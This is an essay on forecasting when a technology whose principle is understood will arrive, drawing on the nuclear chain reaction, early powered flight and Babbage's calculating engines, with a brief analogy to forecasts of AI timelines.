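# Forecasting capabilities whose principle is known but whose key enabler is missing

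## What it means to know the principle and lack the enabler

Technology forecasting tries to estimate what machines, materials and methods will be able to do, and when. Much of it concerns things that scientists understand long before anyone can make them. People knew roughly how a wing lifts a machine decades before the Wright brothers made a powered flight, and Charles Babbage designed a general mechanical computer in the 1830s but never finished building it. Physicists knew what makes the Sun burn before they could hold such hot matter together on Earth, and biologists could describe how a healthy gene might treat an inherited disease well before they could get one safely into a patient's cells. People who argue about when artificial intelligence (AI) will match humans at virtually every mental task often reason in a similar way, holding that the approach is sound but some ingredient is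 missing.

A *capability* is something a technology can reliably do, such as carry a person in powered flight. The *principle* is the understanding of why the capability is possible and roughly how it would work. An *enabler* is a part, material, method or resource needed to put the principle into practice. Most capabilities need several enablers, and the last to arrive, the *bottleneck*, determines when the capability becomes available.

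### Szilard's missing element

The nuclear chain reaction is one example, with nine years between the idea and the first reactor. In 1932 James Chadwick discovered the neutron, which has no electric charge, so an atomic nucleus does not repel it as it repels a proton. In September 1933 Leo Szilard realised that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it would sustain a reaction, as he recalled in *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968).

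In a neutron chain reaction, one neutron yields two, two yield four, and after eighty doublings there are more than 10^24, about the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. The mass has to be large because neutrons escape through the surface, and a larger mass loses a smaller share of them. Szilard worked this out in a patent application in the spring of 1934, before anyone knew of an element that released two neutrons for each one it absorbed.

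The principle of a nuclear chain reaction was known before its enabler. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the enabler in Berlin in December 1938, when they bombarded uranium with neutrons and detected barium, whose atoms have little more than half the mass of uranium atoms. The uranium nucleus had split in two, a process now called fission. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor.

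### Three claims inside one forecast

Anyone who forecasts such a capability makes three claims, any one of which could be wrong on its own: that the capability is possible, that the lack of a particular enabler is what prevents it, and that someone will supply that enabler by a certain date.

The famous failure to judge what was possible is Ernest Rutherford's. On 11 September 1933 Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke at a scientific meeting in Leicester and reviewed a quarter-century of work on changing one element into another. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) quotes the next day's *Times*, which reported that he granted a single reaction might release far more energy than the incoming proton supplied. But he said that the process would lose energy on average, and that anyone who looked to it for power "was talking moonshine". Szilard read a newspaper report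 of the speech and was thinking about it on the walk that ended at the traffic light.

How wrong Rutherford was depends on which version of his remark one takes. He was discussing proton beams from a new accelerator, and Backreaction, a physics blog, compares drawing power from them to making antimatter at a particle laboratory in order to burn it as fuel. He was right about that route. One printed version limits the remark to the means and knowledge of the day, and that version is also true. But a 1939 biography, cited by the editors of Szilard's memoir, has him add that commercial control of atomic energy was "not likely ever". That claim covers every route, including those nobody had thought of, and he had no grounds for it. According to The New York Review of Books, Szilard objected that even Rutherford could not know what someone else might invent.

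The historian John Jenkin argues, in a paper that Backreaction summarises, that Rutherford knew neutrons might open a way to atomic energy and deliberately played down the prospect because he feared a new weapon. Such a motive is hard to establish, but Jenkin's account fits one detail of the report in *Nature*, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), whose writer called the neutron "a very powerful weapon of research" shortly before relaying the moonshine warning. If Jenkin is right, that warning was not a sincere forecast, and Rutherford's public words are poor evidence of what he privately expected.

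Szilard correctly judged that a nuclear chain reaction was possible but misidentified the missing enabler. He settled on beryllium because the accepted masses of the elements implied that its nucleus had enough spare mass to break into lighter particles and a neutron. Hans Bethe later found that the figure for helium was wrong, and beryllium turned out to be stable. The historian Alex Wellerstein describes other problems with Szilard's patent on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog. The beryllium reaction that Szilard hoped would multiply neutrons absorbs energy instead of releasing it, and much of the rest of the scheme relies on clusters of two or four neutrons that nobody had shown to exist. Wellerstein concludes that a sensible reader in 1935 could have dismissed the patent. One reader of the post replied that the clusters were a respectable idea, since Rutherford had proposed them in 1920. They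 were still speculative, though, which made them a weak basis for a power station.

Szilard had also drafted, and then removed, a clause naming uranium and thorium as elements whose nuclei could break apart and release energy. Uranium was the right answer, but he had picked both elements because they are radioactive, which does not by itself make an element suitable.

Szilard offered no date, but H. G. Wells had done so twenty years earlier in *The World Set Free*, a 1913 novel that Szilard read in 1932. Wells placed the discovery of artificial radioactivity in 1933, within months of the real event, and a world war fought with atomic bombs in 1956, eleven years after Hiroshima. These dates were remarkably good. But Wells wrote before anyone had discovered the neutron, and he didn't explain what would have to be discovered first, so nobody in 1913 could have known that his guess was better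 than others.

### Four kinds of missing enabler

How well anyone can predict when a missing enabler will arrive depends mostly on how much they know about it. It helps to sort missing enablers into four kinds.

**Named and measurable.** Forecasters know what is missing and can put numbers on both its present level and the level required, the *threshold*. After 1939 the problem of building a reactor took this form, with one quantity to measure. This was the reproduction factor *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces to carry on the reaction. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. When measurements began in July 1941, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), nobody knew whether *k* could exceed 1, because impurities absorb some neutrons and others escape. Tests on smaller assemblies showed that it could,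 and researchers could then track the remaining progress by measurement.

*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how the team gauged how close their pile was to a self-sustaining reaction. They stacked graphite and uranium in layers and measured the neutron activity at the centre as the pile grew. From this they calculated the square of the pile's effective radius divided by the activity, a ratio that would fall to zero when the pile was large enough. The ratio was 390 at layer 15, 149 at layer 36, 25 at layer 51 and 9.5 at layer 54. The curve reached zero at about layer 56, and the reactor ran after the team added layer 57.

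Forecasters can rarely measure how far away a missing enabler is, and even a measurable gap can be misjudged. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged a gas turbine for aircraft impractical because it would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, while the piston engines then flying weighed slightly over one. Within a year the British were running a gas turbine that weighed four-tenths of a pound per horsepower. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), the economist Nathan Rosenberg describes this as a failure to foresee later improvement.

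For some missing enablers, people can state what they need but have no running measure of how close they are. Safely delivering genes into cells was long a problem of this type. Szilard's search was somewhat similar. He could state exactly what test an element had to pass, and he planned to try all ninety-two in turn. But each trial would end in a yes or a no, so a string of failures would shorten the list without showing how much longer the search would take.

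Sometimes people name the wrong enabler. Beryllium is a clear example, and indium came next. In 1938 Szilard spent two weeks in Rochester, New York, investigating an oddity in indium's radioactivity that he hoped was a sign of splitting, but he found an ordinary explanation. Babbage's engines may be another example, if poor machining was not really what stopped him. People who name the wrong enabler watch the wrong thing, so they may report steady progress towards something that will not help, or despair when it fails.

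With indium ruled out, Szilard despaired. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, to which he had assigned the patent, and asked to withdraw it because he could not make the process work. Hahn and Strassmann found barium that month. Szilard heard of their result in January from his friend Eugene Wigner, and on 26 January he telegraphed to cancel the letter.

The enabler is **unnamed** when nobody has identified what is missing. Szilard had described a reaction that would release spare neutrons. Fission does this, but hardly anyone had thought a heavy nucleus could break in half; the chemist Ida Noddack is the usual exception. Fermi had split uranium by bombarding it with neutrons in 1934, but he and nearly everyone else mistook the products for new, heavier elements until the end of 1938. Szilard might have caught the mistake if he had been able to run his survey, since uranium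 was on the list and he would have been looking for spare neutrons. He needed about £2,000, which the chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann tried and failed to raise.

The four kinds describe what people know at a given time, so a single enabler can pass through several of them, as Szilard's did in five years.

### Complementary inventions

The discovery of fission gave Szilard the element he was looking for, but the first reactor didn't run until nearly four years later. Rosenberg's essay explains that gaps like this are normal because an invention's value, and when it becomes valuable, often depend on another invention that may not exist yet.

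His main example is the laser. Einstein worked out the physics behind it in 1916, some 45 years before anyone built one. Bell Labs' patent lawyers at first declined to apply for a patent on it, arguing that light had never mattered to telephony. Their reasoning had some merit, since the glass fibre of the early 1960s could not carry telephone traffic. But they had judged the laser on its own, and its value to the telephone business depended on better fibre, which nobody could yet make. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, while the first fibre-optic one, in 1988, carried 40,000.

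Different complements can also arrive at different speeds after the same invention. Cheap electricity from the dynamo in the early 1880s led almost at once to an electrochemical industry that made aluminium. Factories powered by electric motors took about forty years to show up in measured productivity, because owners had to redesign their buildings around the new power source and many waited for the old ones to wear out first. The last enabler for these factories was partly a change in how people organised work, which a list of missing components would have left out.

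Rosenberg adds that an invention raises demand for whatever it lacks, so the past supply of an enabler is a poor guide to its future supply. Chain-reaction research supports this. Fermi thought that getting very large amounts of sufficiently pure graphite and uranium was probably the project's greatest difficulty, and the official US account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, also calls it a major part of the problem. Sufficiently pure uranium metal, which nobody had wanted before, was not available in any quantity until November 1942, when three suppliers delivered several tons within weeks. The project had once failed to find £2,000, but by then it was spending $1.5 million on the pile, by its builders' joking estimate.

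The uranium metal was less clearly the bottleneck. Fermi's tests gave *k* as 1.067 for the metal lattice and 1.039 for the uranium oxide lattice, so a larger pile of oxide alone should have worked too, given enough pure graphite. Even with the records open, it can be hard to tell which part came last and which only made the work easier.

Rosenberg calls his evidence anecdotal, and he chose it from inventions that succeeded. Most of it also concerns what people did with a device after it worked. Using it to estimate when a device will first work extends his argument, though the reactor example suggests that the extension is fair.

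### Median, distribution and hazard rate

A forecast of when a missing enabler will arrive should usually be a *probability distribution* over possible years rather than a single year, and it should include the chance that the enabler never arrives. The *median* is the year by which the chance of arrival reaches one half. The *hazard rate* is the chance that the enabler arrives in the next short period, given that it has not arrived yet.

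Suppose an enabler has a constant hazard rate of 5 per cent a year. The chance that it is still missing after *n* years is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below one half in the fourteenth year, the median. The chance that it has arrived reaches 10 per cent a little after two years and 90 per cent in the forty-fifth year. "About fourteen years" is a correct summary of this forecast, but it leaves out the range, which is most of what a planner would want to know.

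The small chance that an enabler will be found early can be the most important part of a forecast. In early 1939 the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he meant by calling a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility", and Fermi put it at 10 per cent. Rabi answered that 10 per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilard also took the possibility seriously. He borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and on the afternoon of 3 March he and Walter Zinn observed the neutrons that fission gives off, at Columbia University. Their result did not show that Fermi's estimate was wrong, since events with a 10 per cent chance happen one time in ten.

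Rosenberg doubts that numbers like Fermi's are always available. He argues that people were closer to ignorance than to uncertainty about the eventual uses of a laser or a computer, and lacked even a slightly informative probability distribution. This objection is serious when no one has identified the enabler, but much weaker once someone has found it, because the hazard rate then changes. In 1937, a physicist had little basis for choosing between one in a hundred and one in a thousand as the yearly chance of a working reactor. Two years later, the same physicist could list what remained to be done and begin to measure it.

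## Powered flight: engine weight and the control problem

In 1809, Sir George Cayley began a series of papers that correctly stated the principle of powered flight. Powered flight followed ninety-four years later, whereas the chain reaction went from idea to working reactor in nine. *On Aerial Navigation* (1809) reduced the problem to making a surface carry a given weight by using power against the resistance of the air. When a slightly tilted wing moves forward, the air pushes it mostly upwards and a little backwards. If an engine overcomes the backward part, the machine stays up.

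Cayley also wrote that flight needed only a "first mover", or engine, that gave more power for its weight than animal muscle. James Watt's steam engines were far too heavy, because their walls had to withstand the pressure of the atmosphere. But Cayley thought that an engine using high-pressure steam in thin tubes could produce one horsepower and weigh about 160 pounds, including an hour's coal and water. It would do the work of six men and weigh little more than one man. He also mentioned an engine that burned oil of tar and could weigh as little as 50 pounds per horsepower, and he suggested firing gas and air under a piston, which is roughly how the Wright brothers' engine worked. He was confident that people would "soon" travel by air with their families and goods.

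### The power needed for level flight

A short formula explains why "soon" was wrong:

P = W·v / ((L/D)·η)

Here P is the engine power needed for level flight, W is the total weight, v is the airspeed, and η is the fraction of engine power that the propellers turn into useful push. L is lift, D is drag (the air's backward push), and L/D is the number of pounds the wings carry for each pound of drag. In steady level flight, lift equals weight and the propellers' push equals drag, so the push needed is W divided by L/D. Multiplying that push by v gives the useful power, and dividing by η accounts for the power the propellers waste.

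In Cayley's example, a pull of 21 pounds would keep a man and machine weighing 200 pounds together aloft at 35 feet per second. This implies a lift-to-drag ratio of about 9.5 and takes 1.3 horsepower even with a perfect propeller. At that power, his steam engine would have weighed over 200 pounds, more than the man and machine together. The tar engine would have weighed about 67 pounds, leaving about 130 for the man, the wings and the fuel.

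The glider he had built was much worse than his example. It sailed down a hill at about 18 degrees, and a steady glide at that angle means a lift-to-drag ratio of only about 3. The 200-pound machine would therefore have needed about 4 horsepower, and even a tar engine that powerful would have outweighed the machine.

Cayley may have been encouraged by a false report that a Viennese watchmaker named Degen had raised himself into the air by muscle power. From this he reasoned that an engine as strong as six men would have plenty of power to spare. The published reports omitted the balloon that carried most of Degen's weight.

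The Wright brothers gave most of the figures for their 1903 Flyer in an article for The Century in September 1908. The machine weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot, and its propellers turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work. On the last flight of 17 December 1903, it covered 852 feet over the ground in 59 seconds against a 20-mile-an-hour wind, so its airspeed was about 30 miles an hour, or 44 feet per second. Weight times airspeed is then 33,000 foot-pounds per second, or 60 horsepower. Dividing by 0.66 gives 91, so the engine had to supply 91 horsepower divided by the lift-to-drag ratio.

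The engine gave about 12 horsepower, so the Flyer must have had a lift-to-drag ratio of about 7.6 to stay up. With the ratio of Cayley's glider, it would have needed 30 horsepower. Better wings therefore helped as much as making the engine two and a half times as powerful without adding weight. The threshold that an engine had to reach fell whenever someone improved the wings or the propellers.

### Forecasts before Kitty Hawk

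In a letter of 8 December 1896 to Baden Baden-Powell, the physicist Lord Kelvin declined to join the Aeronautical Society, writing that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning". Popular lists of bad predictions quote him as saying that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible, but Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes*, which prints the letter, gives no authentic source for those words.

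Kelvin's letter gave no reason, so there was no argument to check. Seven months earlier, an unmanned steam-driven model built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, had flown more than half a mile. In a newspaper interview in April 1902 Kelvin did give a reason, though only against airships, saying that no motive power could drive a balloon through the air. Alberto Santos-Dumont had already done this in 1901, when he steered an airship three and a half miles and back in half an hour, according to a 1904 survey by the engineer Octave Chanute, reprinted by Today in Science History. Kelvin was wrong on the most basic question, whether flight was possible at all.

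In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that a machine able to carry even one man would need "some new metal or some new force", though he did not call flight impossible. His main argument was the square-cube law. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so a design that works at one size fails at a larger one. He concluded that the first successful flyer would be built by a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. But Langley's model, which weighed roughly 25 pounds, had flown five years earlier.

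The law is sound, and the Wrights had run into it as boys, when each bigger copy of a toy helicopter flew worse than the one before. But it applies only to exact scale copies. Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that a builder could change the design as the machine grew, in effect by multiplying small units. Newcomb granted that this was "quite true", then moved on to a joke.

Newcomb specified the missing material as a sheet of metal twenty metres square and a millimetre thick, as stiff as a board and weighing no more than a ton. That is more than 4,300 square feet of wing. In the summer of 1901, just before his article appeared, the Wrights were carrying a man down the dunes of North Carolina on 308 square feet. Newcomb had named an enabler with a measurable threshold, but flight did not need it.

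He also thought the aerodynamics was settled, writing that experiments on air resistance allowed anyone to compute the wing required for a given weight. The Wrights were finding that same summer that they could not compute it from such experiments.

In October 1903, after the first public failure of Langley's man-carrying machine, Newcomb hardened his position in an article reprinted in his *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). He asked for "a great discovery, not a great invention". He considered it as well demonstrated as any physical fact could be that no combination of known materials, machines and forces would let men fly long distances.

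Some of his supporting objections rested on bad numbers. He asked how a pilot travelling at several hundred feet per second could stop, but he got that speed by assuming a wing only ten feet square. The Flyer, which had a much larger wing area, flew at 44 feet per second. He also expected any engine failure to be fatal, but by 1908 the Wrights were routinely switching off the motor high in the air and gliding down to land.

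His whole argument rested on a general rule that people almost never solve a problem that defeated their predecessors unless they discover some means their predecessors did not know of. This is a claim about base rates, and he supported it with the example of squaring the circle, which mathematicians had proved impossible. The example was a poor match for flight, because engines were getting lighter every decade and gliders were already carrying people, while attempts to square the circle were not getting any closer.

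Newcomb conceded little afterwards. The Dominion, a New Zealand newspaper, reported in *The Limits of Flight* (1908) that he still did not share the public's impression of great practical progress. In 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* recalled Newcomb's demonstration after the long-distance flight in its title.

Two days after Langley's failure, a mostly jeering New York Times editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* (1903), put the wait for flight at one to ten million years. *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule*, from EAA, an association of American amateur aviators, quotes the editorial's reasoning that a bird with rudimentary wings might take a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and one with no wings ten thousand, so mathematicians and mechanics might need a thousand times longer. The editorial gave no reason for the multiplication, and its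 estimate was absurd because the writer took the pace of evolution as a guide to the pace of engineering. Powered flight came 69 days later. The writer did allow that flight might be possible, and in a closing aside he named the same obstacle as Newcomb, the weight of strong materials.

In a 1908 speech in Paris, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. Wilbur had made the forecast seriously and with better information than anyone else had. He knew that flight was possible and what the obstacles were, so only his date was wrong. The 1901 season had gone badly, and The Century article describes the brothers' discovery that the calculations behind every flying machine so far were unreliable. Wilbur took this as a sign of how far there was to go, but once the brothers knew the tables were wrong, they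 were able to make better ones within months.

### Engines and bird muscle

The forecasters might have done better if they had plotted engine power against weight. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo tried this in retrospect in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). He guessed that power-to-weight ratio was the key variable and that flight must have come soon after engines matched bird muscle. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then collected figures for engines of the period, focusing on those built before 1910. In the resulting graph, the ratio climbs over time, and powered flight arrives at about the point where engines match bird muscle. Kokotajlo concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented flight but not the decade in which it was invented. He was drawing an analogy to AI, with computing power in the role of engine power.

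The data are rough. Nanjajjar could not find power or weight for many engines, and most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, which makes the engine look heavier for its power than it was. The bar for birds comes from one species. Kokotajlo argues that errors of this size, even a factor of two in the bird figure, would barely change the graph. His argument seems fair for a claim about decades.

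A more serious problem is that Kokotajlo chose the threshold after the event. He made his guess before he saw the engine data, but he already knew when people had first flown. In 1809 Cayley proposed almost the same threshold, the power-to-weight ratio of muscle, but did not specify whose muscle. He saw no proof that a man was weaker than a bird, pound for pound. Kokotajlo's figures put human muscle, even at its peak, at about a tenth as powerful as bird muscle for its weight. A Victorian who compared engines with "muscle" could therefore have set the threshold wrong by a factor of ten from this ambiguity alone. Kokotajlo himself calls the case weak evidence because it is a single example.

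Bird muscle is a sensible benchmark for engines. Birds fly with good wings, so an engine that matches their muscles in power for its weight should be able to carry a machine whose wings are nearly as good. The benchmark doesn't show how soon anyone would build such wings or learn to steer with them.

### Langley's better engine

Langley's man-carrying Aerodrome is the obvious test of whether engine power was what mattered. Its engine, built by his assistant Charles Manly, produced several times as much power per pound as the Wrights'. The usual figures are about 52 horsepower from some 200 pounds, against about 12 horsepower from some 180. With its pilot, the whole machine weighed roughly 750 pounds, about as much as the Flyer.

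On those figures the Aerodrome had more than enough power. If its propellers were only 50 per cent efficient, about what The Century article implies for Langley's, the formula shows that it needed a lift-to-drag ratio of only 2.3 for level flight at 30 miles an hour. Cayley's glider had achieved a higher ratio a century earlier. Yet the Aerodrome dropped into the Potomac River as soon as it left its launcher on 7 October 1903, and it failed again on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights flew.

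The cause of the Aerodrome's failure is still disputed. Langley's side blamed the launching gear, and many later engineers have blamed wings too weak for the load. *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome* (1903), an article written after one of the trials, defended him by arguing that no scientist succeeds in every experiment. The aviator Glenn Curtiss later got the machine into the air, but Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong* points out that he redesigned it first and that it still barely flew. Curtiss was also fighting the Wrights over patents, so he had a reason to want it to fly.

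Whichever explanation is right, a good engine was not enough. That does not refute Kokotajlo, because his claim is about decades, and Langley's failure and the Wrights' success came within ten weeks of each other. The Wrights flew with an engine several times worse than Langley's, which suggests that engines were already well past the threshold for flight by 1903.

But if engines were already lighter than they needed to be, they were probably not the bottleneck. The inventor Hiram Maxim built a large steam-driven machine in the 1890s, and even Newcomb accepted that it could rise from its rails under its own power. Maxim gave up after spending $100,000. He had enough power for lift about nine years before Kitty Hawk, but no way to control the machine in the air.

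### Control, air data and propellers

The Wrights divided the field into two schools. Langley and Maxim concentrated on power, while Chanute and the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal concentrated on gliding. The brothers sided with the gliding school, partly because they disliked the waste of putting expensive machinery on wings that nobody knew how to manage. They wrote that balance was the one point almost no experimenter had mastered. Cayley had considered the problem solved in 1809, when he announced, based on a glider sailing down a hill, that he had long since achieved "perfect steadiness, safety, and steerage".

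Designers before the Wrights tried to make machines that righted themselves, for example by setting the wings in a shallow V. This worked in calm air but made the machine rock in wind. Lilienthal shifted his body weight instead, until a crash killed him in 1896. The Wrights saw that his method could not scale, because a pilot's weight and range of movement are limited, while the force of a gust grows with wing area and wind speed. They built wings that the pilot could twist, so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other. The wind then supplied the correcting force, which grew along with the force of the gust.

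Twisting the wings also increased drag on the wing at the steeper angle, so that wing slowed down and dropped, and the machine turned the wrong way. The brothers solved this with a movable rudder that worked together with the twist.

The other problem was lift, because the 1901 glider produced far less than the published tables predicted. The brothers found that respected authorities disagreed by 50 per cent over even the simplest measurement, the pressure of wind on a flat plate facing it squarely. They built two testing machines and measured nearly fifty wing shapes at angles from zero to 45 degrees, in steps of 2.5 degrees. Contrary to every earlier measurement, they found more pressure on a square plate at 30 degrees than at 45. To check this, they fixed two plates to a weather vane at 80 degrees to each other. If they were right, the vane would settle to one side instead of pointing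 straight into the wind, and it did.

In September and October 1902 the Wrights made nearly a thousand glides with a new machine, which confirmed the tables. With good data, the wings of the powered machine were easy to design. The propellers were harder than they expected because marine engineers had only rules of thumb, so the brothers spent several months working out a theory that treated the propeller as a wing moving in a spiral. Their propellers were about a third more efficient than Langley's or Maxim's. With either of those, the Flyer would have needed about 16 horsepower instead of 12.

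The engine takes up very little of the Wright brothers' account. They had planned on eight horsepower and a total weight of 600 pounds, and when the motor produced more power than they expected, they used the surplus to add 150 pounds of strengthening. They judged that their laboratory measurements alone had made an early solution possible. They had an interest in making this claim, since they were trying to sell aeroplanes and had a patent to protect, but the order in which they did the work supports it.

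Kokotajlo replies that control becomes easier as engines improve. He argues that with an engine a hundred times more powerful for its weight, people could have flown with crude and inefficient designs, and somebody would have managed it without the Wrights. The extra 150 pounds of strengthening is a small example of this. However, his illustration was a craft with rotors on its tips, kept steady by a low centre of gravity, and he has since conceded that a low centre of gravity would not steady it. Early experimenters had made the same mistake, and the Wrights described in 1908 how such a machine swings like a pendulum.

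The Wrights solved the control problem on gliders, with no engine, which is also awkward for his argument. Someone could probably have built the 1902 glider decades earlier out of wood, cloth and wire, as Cayley nearly did.

A better defence of the "which decade" claim is that light engines drew people to the control problem. The Wrights called 1885 to 1900 a period of unexampled activity in aeronautics, and a light enough engine became a realistic prospect in those same years. Until then, learning to balance a glider had little practical value. This resembles Rosenberg's point that an invention raises demand for whatever it still lacks. If so, the engine trend predicted the effort on control, even though better engines did not solve the control problem.

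It is harder to say how much the date of the first powered flight depended on the Wrights. By their account, most others in the field had died, failed or given up by 1900, and the brothers were themselves discouraged after 1901. If they had stopped, the first to fly might have been Santos-Dumont, who flew 220 metres in France in 1906. European experimenters knew something of the Wrights' gliders by then, so his flight is imperfect evidence of what would have happened without them, but it makes a delay of a few years more plausible than one of several decades.

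Adequate control also came later than the first flight. In 1904 the Flyer's successor sometimes rolled over in a turn whatever the pilot did, and the Wright brothers did not fully fix the fault until the end of September 1905. A forecaster who tracked only engines would have had no sign of this delay, which came after powered flight had nominally been achieved.

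## Babbage's engines: a wrongly named enabler

Simon Newcomb thought that flight was waiting for a new metal, and the Wright brothers proved him wrong within two months. A similar mistake about Charles Babbage's calculating engines lasted for more than a century. Babbage, an English mathematician, worked on the engines on and off from 1821 until his death in 1871 and never finished one. Histories of computing usually said he failed because Victorian workshops could not make the parts precisely enough. In 1985 the Science Museum in London began building one of the engines to test this explanation.

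### How the two engines worked

In Babbage's time, astronomers, navigators and insurers looked up logarithms and similar figures in printed tables. People calculated and typeset these tables by hand and made many mistakes. Babbage designed his *Difference Engine* to calculate the tables using only addition, and to print them.

The method relies on the gaps between successive entries in a table, called first differences. In a table of cubes, the first differences between 27, 64 and 125 are 37 and 61. The gaps between first differences are the second differences, and the gaps between those are the third differences, which for cubes are always 6.

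| Number | Cube | First difference | Second difference | Third difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 19 | 12 | 6 |
| 4 | 64 | 37 | 18 | 6 |
| 5 | 125 | 61 | 24 | 6 |
| 6 | 216 | 91 | 30 | 6 |

Each row follows from the one above it by three additions. To get from the row for 4 to the row for 5, add 6 to 18 to make 24, add 24 to 37 to make 61, and add 61 to 64 to make 125. The same method works for any polynomial (a sum of multiples of powers of a number), and over a short range a polynomial can approximate a logarithm or a sine very closely. Babbage's second design, Difference Engine No. 2, could work with seven orders of difference and numbers of 31 digits.

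Each digit in Babbage's engine is a toothed wheel with ten positions, and a column of wheels holds one number. Carrying is the hard part, because adding 1 to a row of nines has to move every wheel in the column. The engine first adds all the digits at once, and any wheel that passes from 9 to 0 sets a catch. Rotating arms then advance the wheel above each set catch.

The *Analytical Engine*, which Babbage conceived in 1834, was far more ambitious. It had a *store*, which held numbers, and a *mill*, which could add, subtract, multiply and divide them. One string of punched cards specified the operations and another specified the numbers, an idea borrowed from the Jacquard loom.

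The engine could also choose its next step based on its own results. In *Passages from the Life of a Philosopher* (1864), Babbage recalls that the Italian scientist Ottaviano Mossotti could not see how a machine would do this when nobody knew the right course in advance. Babbage's solution used the carrying mechanism. If the engine subtracts 511 from 423, the result falls below zero and a carry runs off the top of the column. That carry moves an arm, which can wind the cards forwards or backwards. The engine could therefore repeat a calculation until the answer changed sign and then move on, much as a modern program does.

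### Testing the machining explanation

Ada Lovelace, a mathematician and friend of Babbage, wrote the fullest account of the Analytical Engine published in his lifetime. Her *Notes by the Translator* (1843) mentions contemporaries who doubted that "the powers of mechanism" would be adequate in practice. But their doubts were about what might go wrong, and Doron Swade, the curator who led the museum's project, found no evidence from the period that poor machining had stopped the work. His *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer* (1993) describes how his team tackled the question in practice.

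The team chose Difference Engine No. 2 because its drawings, from 1847 to 1849, had survived intact. To find out how precisely Victorians could work, two of the museum's advisers first measured some of the thousands of parts that Babbage's engineer, Joseph Clement, had made for the first Difference Engine. Parts that should have been identical matched to within 1.5 to 2 thousandths of an inch, about a twentieth of a millimetre. The museum then had the new parts made with modern tools but, according to the Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel*, took care not to exceed the precision available to Babbage.

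On 29 November 1991 the engine calculated the first hundred values in a table of seventh powers without a mistake. Swade writes that it has made no errors since. The printing mechanism, which doubled the number of parts to 8,000, followed in 2002.

The museum was not neutral. When its exhibition opened on 27 June 1991, Tech Monitor reported that the exhibition was intended to use the engine to prove that politics and money had defeated Babbage. At that point the engine had never completed a full calculation and kept jamming for reasons nobody understood. Its eventual success is more convincing because it could easily have failed in public.

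Swade's team also had to correct the design. Babbage's drawings showed the carrying mechanism turning the wrong way and included no means of locking the wheels after an operator had set the starting numbers. The team fixed these faults using only devices available to Babbage, and added a gear that made the handle four times easier to turn. Babbage would presumably have found the same faults while building, as engineers usually do.

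Precision did matter. Parts from computer-controlled machines were not interchangeable, and fitters had to adjust them by hand to within a few thousandths of an inch, especially in the carrying mechanism. So Clement's work was good enough, but only by a small margin.

A fragment of the first engine had already supported the same conclusion. In 1832 Clement assembled about 2,000 of the engine's parts into a small calculator that still runs perfectly.

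### Money, quarrels and a lack of customers

If Victorian machining was good enough, something else must have stopped Babbage. His first engine was certainly expensive. The British government had spent £17,470 on it by the time it paid Clement's last bill in 1834, when a steam locomotive cost about £800. Clement had made roughly 12,000 of the 25,000 parts, so each cost nearly £1.50, including design and tools. At that rate, the 8,000 parts of Difference Engine No. 2 would have cost nearly £12,000, about the price of fifteen locomotives.

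The immediate cause of the stoppage was a quarrel in 1833 over the compensation Clement wanted for moving his workshop closer to Babbage's house. When they could not agree, Clement dismissed his workmen. Babbage later called Clement's extravagant demands the main reason the project ended, but he was not an impartial witness.

Others blamed Babbage for abandoning one machine to design a better one. Lovelace flatly rejected this, saying that work on the Difference Engine had stopped long before he thought of the Analytical Engine. The order of events supports her, although the gap was shorter than she implies. Bromley (1982), in *Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, 1838*, dates the first notes on the new machine to the middle of 1834, about a year after the quarrel. But the government did not formally withdraw until 1842, and for most of that time Babbage was openly working on a far more advanced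 machine than the one it had paid for. That can't have helped his case, and Lovelace herself allowed that the new invention might have added slightly to existing difficulties.

The government acted partly on the advice of George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, who called the engine "worthless". Airy had a reasonable argument. The Computer History Museum's *A Brief History* explains that some experts thought existing tables were accurate enough, and others saw no use for twenty or more digits when scientists could measure only a few. Experts in Sweden and France also rejected the engines as a way of making tables.

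Swade, in *Automatic Computation*, thinks that Babbage's supporters made the wrong case for him. In 1834 the popular lecturer Dionysius Lardner publicised the engine as a cure for errors, citing 3,700 acknowledged mistakes in forty volumes of tables. He ignored that widely used tables had been getting more accurate for decades as people found the mistakes. Babbage was more interested in new mathematics. For example, he wanted to turn the handle until the result reached zero, and so solve equations that had no known method of solution. Very few people were interested in this, and none of them had £17,000 to spend on an engine.

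The best evidence about demand comes from Sweden. Georg Scheutz, a printer, read about Babbage's engine and built his own version with his teenage son Edvard. They finished a wooden-framed prototype in 1843, using hand tools and a simple lathe. It handled only three orders of difference, but it worked. They then built two larger metal engines. They sold the first, completed in 1853, to an observatory in Albany, New York, for £1,000, and it seems to have stood mostly idle there, according to the Computer History Museum's *Georg & Edvard Scheutz*. The second, completed in 1859, helped the General Register Office in London calculate life-expectancy tables, but it needed constant attention and saved little money, and both men died bankrupt.

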